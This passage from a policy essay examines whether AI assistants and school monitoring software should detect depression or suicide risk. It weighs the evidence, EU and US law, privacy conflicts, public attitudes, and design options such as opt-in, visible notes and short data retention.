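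No independent research has confirmed that the software saves lives, according to Associated Press reporting cited by the Knight Institute. EdSurge's *What Do We Know About the Edtech Services That Watch Students?* (2025) likewise finds little evidence that these services work. Some students may still benefit, since administrators in the New York Times investigation said that alerts had led struggling students to care. But the AI ethics researcher Benjamin Boudreaux told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention without enough counselors.

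The harms are better documented. Monitoring has revealed details about students' sexuality to people they had not told. Student journalists in Lawrence feared it would threaten their reporting on school staff, and they successfully campaigned to exempt their files from monitoring.

### The law in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing health data unless an exception applies, and an inference can count as health data. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the prohibition on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct. In 2024 it ruled that an online order for a pharmacy medicine is health data, even though the customer may have bought it for someone else. By the same reasoning, a depression score calculated from someone's chats is very probably health data even when it is wrong.

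The most natural exception is explicit consent. Another covers protecting a person's vital interests, but only if they cannot consent. That could apply to a user who has lost consciousness, but hardly to one who is slowly becoming depressed and still writes emails. The GDPR also gives people the right to see, correct and erase data about themselves, and it requires companies to collect only the data they need and keep it only as long as necessary.

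The EU AI Act adds little protection here. It bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, but it defines emotion recognition as inference from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm that the ban covers inferring emotions from how someone types, but not from what they write. A school could therefore scan essays for sadness without breaking this rule, but would need a medical or safety reason to infer sadness from students' typing rhythm. An assistant's voice mode could fall under the definition if it analyzed the user's tone, but probably not if it analyzed only a transcript.

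A company that advertised its assistant as able to detect depression would probably face medical-device rules too, since these cover software intended to diagnose, monitor or predict disease.

### US state laws

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, binds doctors, hospitals and health insurers. It generally doesn't apply to consumer chatbots, and in 2019 Marks described suicide prediction by technology companies as almost completely unregulated. Some states have since filled part of the gap. Washington's My Health My Data Act of 2023 covers health information that a company infers from other data, and it counts inferring as collecting. A company needs the consumer's consent to collect this information unless it is necessary for a service the consumer requested.

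Other state laws require chatbots to respond to danger:

| | California, SB 243 | New York, companion law |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 |
| Which chatbots | Those able to meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship | Those that simulate a relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up personal dialogue |
| Duty | A published protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to crisis services | A protocol to detect such expressions and refer users to crisis services |
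| Enforcement | Lawsuits by people harmed, for at least $1,000 per violation | The attorney general, with fines of up to $15,000 a day |

Both laws concern what a user expresses, and neither requires a company to infer that a user is slowly becoming depressed. It is less clear whether they cover general assistants. California exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but many people use ChatGPT or Claude for companionship as well as work.

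### Duties to detect and duties to collect less

For explicit statements, the two kinds of duty are mostly compatible, because an assistant can recognize a suicidal message and refer the user to a crisis line without storing anything new. From July 2027, California will also require companies to report each year how many referrals they made, but a simple counter can supply that number, and the law bars personal information from the reports.

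Detection conflicts with privacy when a company has to show that its detector works, because finding missed cases requires people to read conversations the detector did not flag, as clinicians did in the audit of Ash. Detecting slow decline makes the conflict worse, because it requires a personal baseline, which takes months of data about someone who is well. Remembering users and asking unprompted how they are feeling are two of the features that New York's law uses to define a companion, so a company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to leave both out.

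Marks notes that doctors may follow a suicide prediction they don't believe, for fear of a malpractice claim if they overrule it and the patient then attempts suicide. A technology company that holds depression scores would be in a similar position. Fear of lawsuits could lead it to call the police too readily or to decide not to look for depression at all.

### The case for detection and the case against silence

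Some people tell an assistant what they tell nobody else, as Sophie Rottenberg did. *Lawsuit Blames a School-Issued Chromebook for Student's Mental Health Crisis* (Vilcarino, 2026) reports on a new case involving a 13-year-old who discussed her mental health with Google's Gemini. The company's computers already process every message, so ignoring warning signs is also a decision with consequences. Relying on friends to raise the alarm would miss many people. Mosseri reports that in the United States, software detected more than 80% of the accounts that Instagram referred to local organizations or emergency services between August and October 2020.

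This is a strong argument for responding to what people say, including things they say only to a machine, but a much weaker one for secretly scoring everyone's mood. Sehgal and colleagues concluded that their model was too weak to justify silent screening of private histories. Users who don't know they are being scored also have no chance to explain a night job or a bereavement. If they found out, those with the most to hide would probably write less openly, and the assistant could lose the disclosures that made it useful.

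In an emergency there may be no time to ask for permission, but a depression that develops over three months leaves plenty. A better detector would weaken the objection about accuracy, but it would not remove the objection about permission.

### What people want

Research cited in *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* suggests that most parents, teachers and school administrators support monitoring for signs that students may harm themselves or others, while students have mixed views. The adults who would receive the alerts thus seem more supportive than the students whose writing is scanned. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* notes that schools mostly scan students' public posts without their explicit knowledge, so a lack of protest doesn't mean that students agree.

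These attitudes may not extend to adults and their assistants. Supporters of school monitoring argue that a school computer is the wrong place for private self-exploration, but that argument doesn't apply to an assistant on someone's own phone. The few adults mentioned earlier who asked for regular check-ins or a contact chosen in advance wanted arrangements they would know about and could take part in.

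The wording of a survey could easily determine its result. Many people would probably support software that "helps prevent suicide", but fewer might agree if the question mentioned that six out of seven alarms would be false, as in the earlier example where 1% of users deteriorate.

### Designs that limit the harm

| Design | What it protects against | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | Secret screening | Misses everyone who doesn't sign up |
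| Notes the user can see and delete | Uncorrected errors | The user may delete the evidence of a bad month |
| Short retention | Leaks, court orders and new uses of old data | Loses the old baseline |
| Processing on the device | Leaks from the company and access by its staff | Smaller models, and a history split between devices |
| Ban on secondary use | Advertising, insurance and sale | None for the individual, but the detector may improve more slowly |

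If a fifth of users opted in and a detector caught 80% of the declines among them, it would catch only 16% of all declines, assuming that these users deteriorated as often as everyone else. However, people who have been depressed before may be more willing to opt in. The detector would then catch a larger share of all declines, and a larger share of its alarms would be correct.

Visible notes could even improve accuracy. A user who reads "often writes after 3 a.m." can add "I work nights now", which explains several false warning signs. Sehgal and colleagues suggest a mild version, an optional summary of recurring themes in someone's conversations. The main risk is that a partner or parent with access to the account could also read the notes.

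A company could detect slow decline without keeping old messages or scores. A control chart requires only the baseline mean and standard deviation, the current running average and the number of scores so far, so the company could score a conversation, update these numbers and delete the score. If it deleted everything after 30 days, including these numbers, it could never observe a rise of more than about two points in the example of the man whose depression score rose by half a point a week. Without the old messages and scores, however, the company would have to start a new baseline whenever it replaced the scoring model, and nobody could check which conversations had caused an alarm.

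Deleting scores achieves little if the company keeps the conversations, because anyone who obtains them can run the inference again. Computing the score on the phone has the same limitation, since the largest models run in data centers and the messages usually leave the phone even if the score doesn't. Keeping the score on the phone would still prevent the company from sorting its users by mood, but also from learning how many people its detector misses.

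A ban on secondary use has to specify whether improving the detector counts as secondary. boyd believed it would have been unethical not to train Crisis Text Line's counselors on past conversations, because the training would help the next person in crisis. A company could ask for separate permission for this purpose, as Slingshot AI did with the Ash users whose sessions clinicians reviewed.
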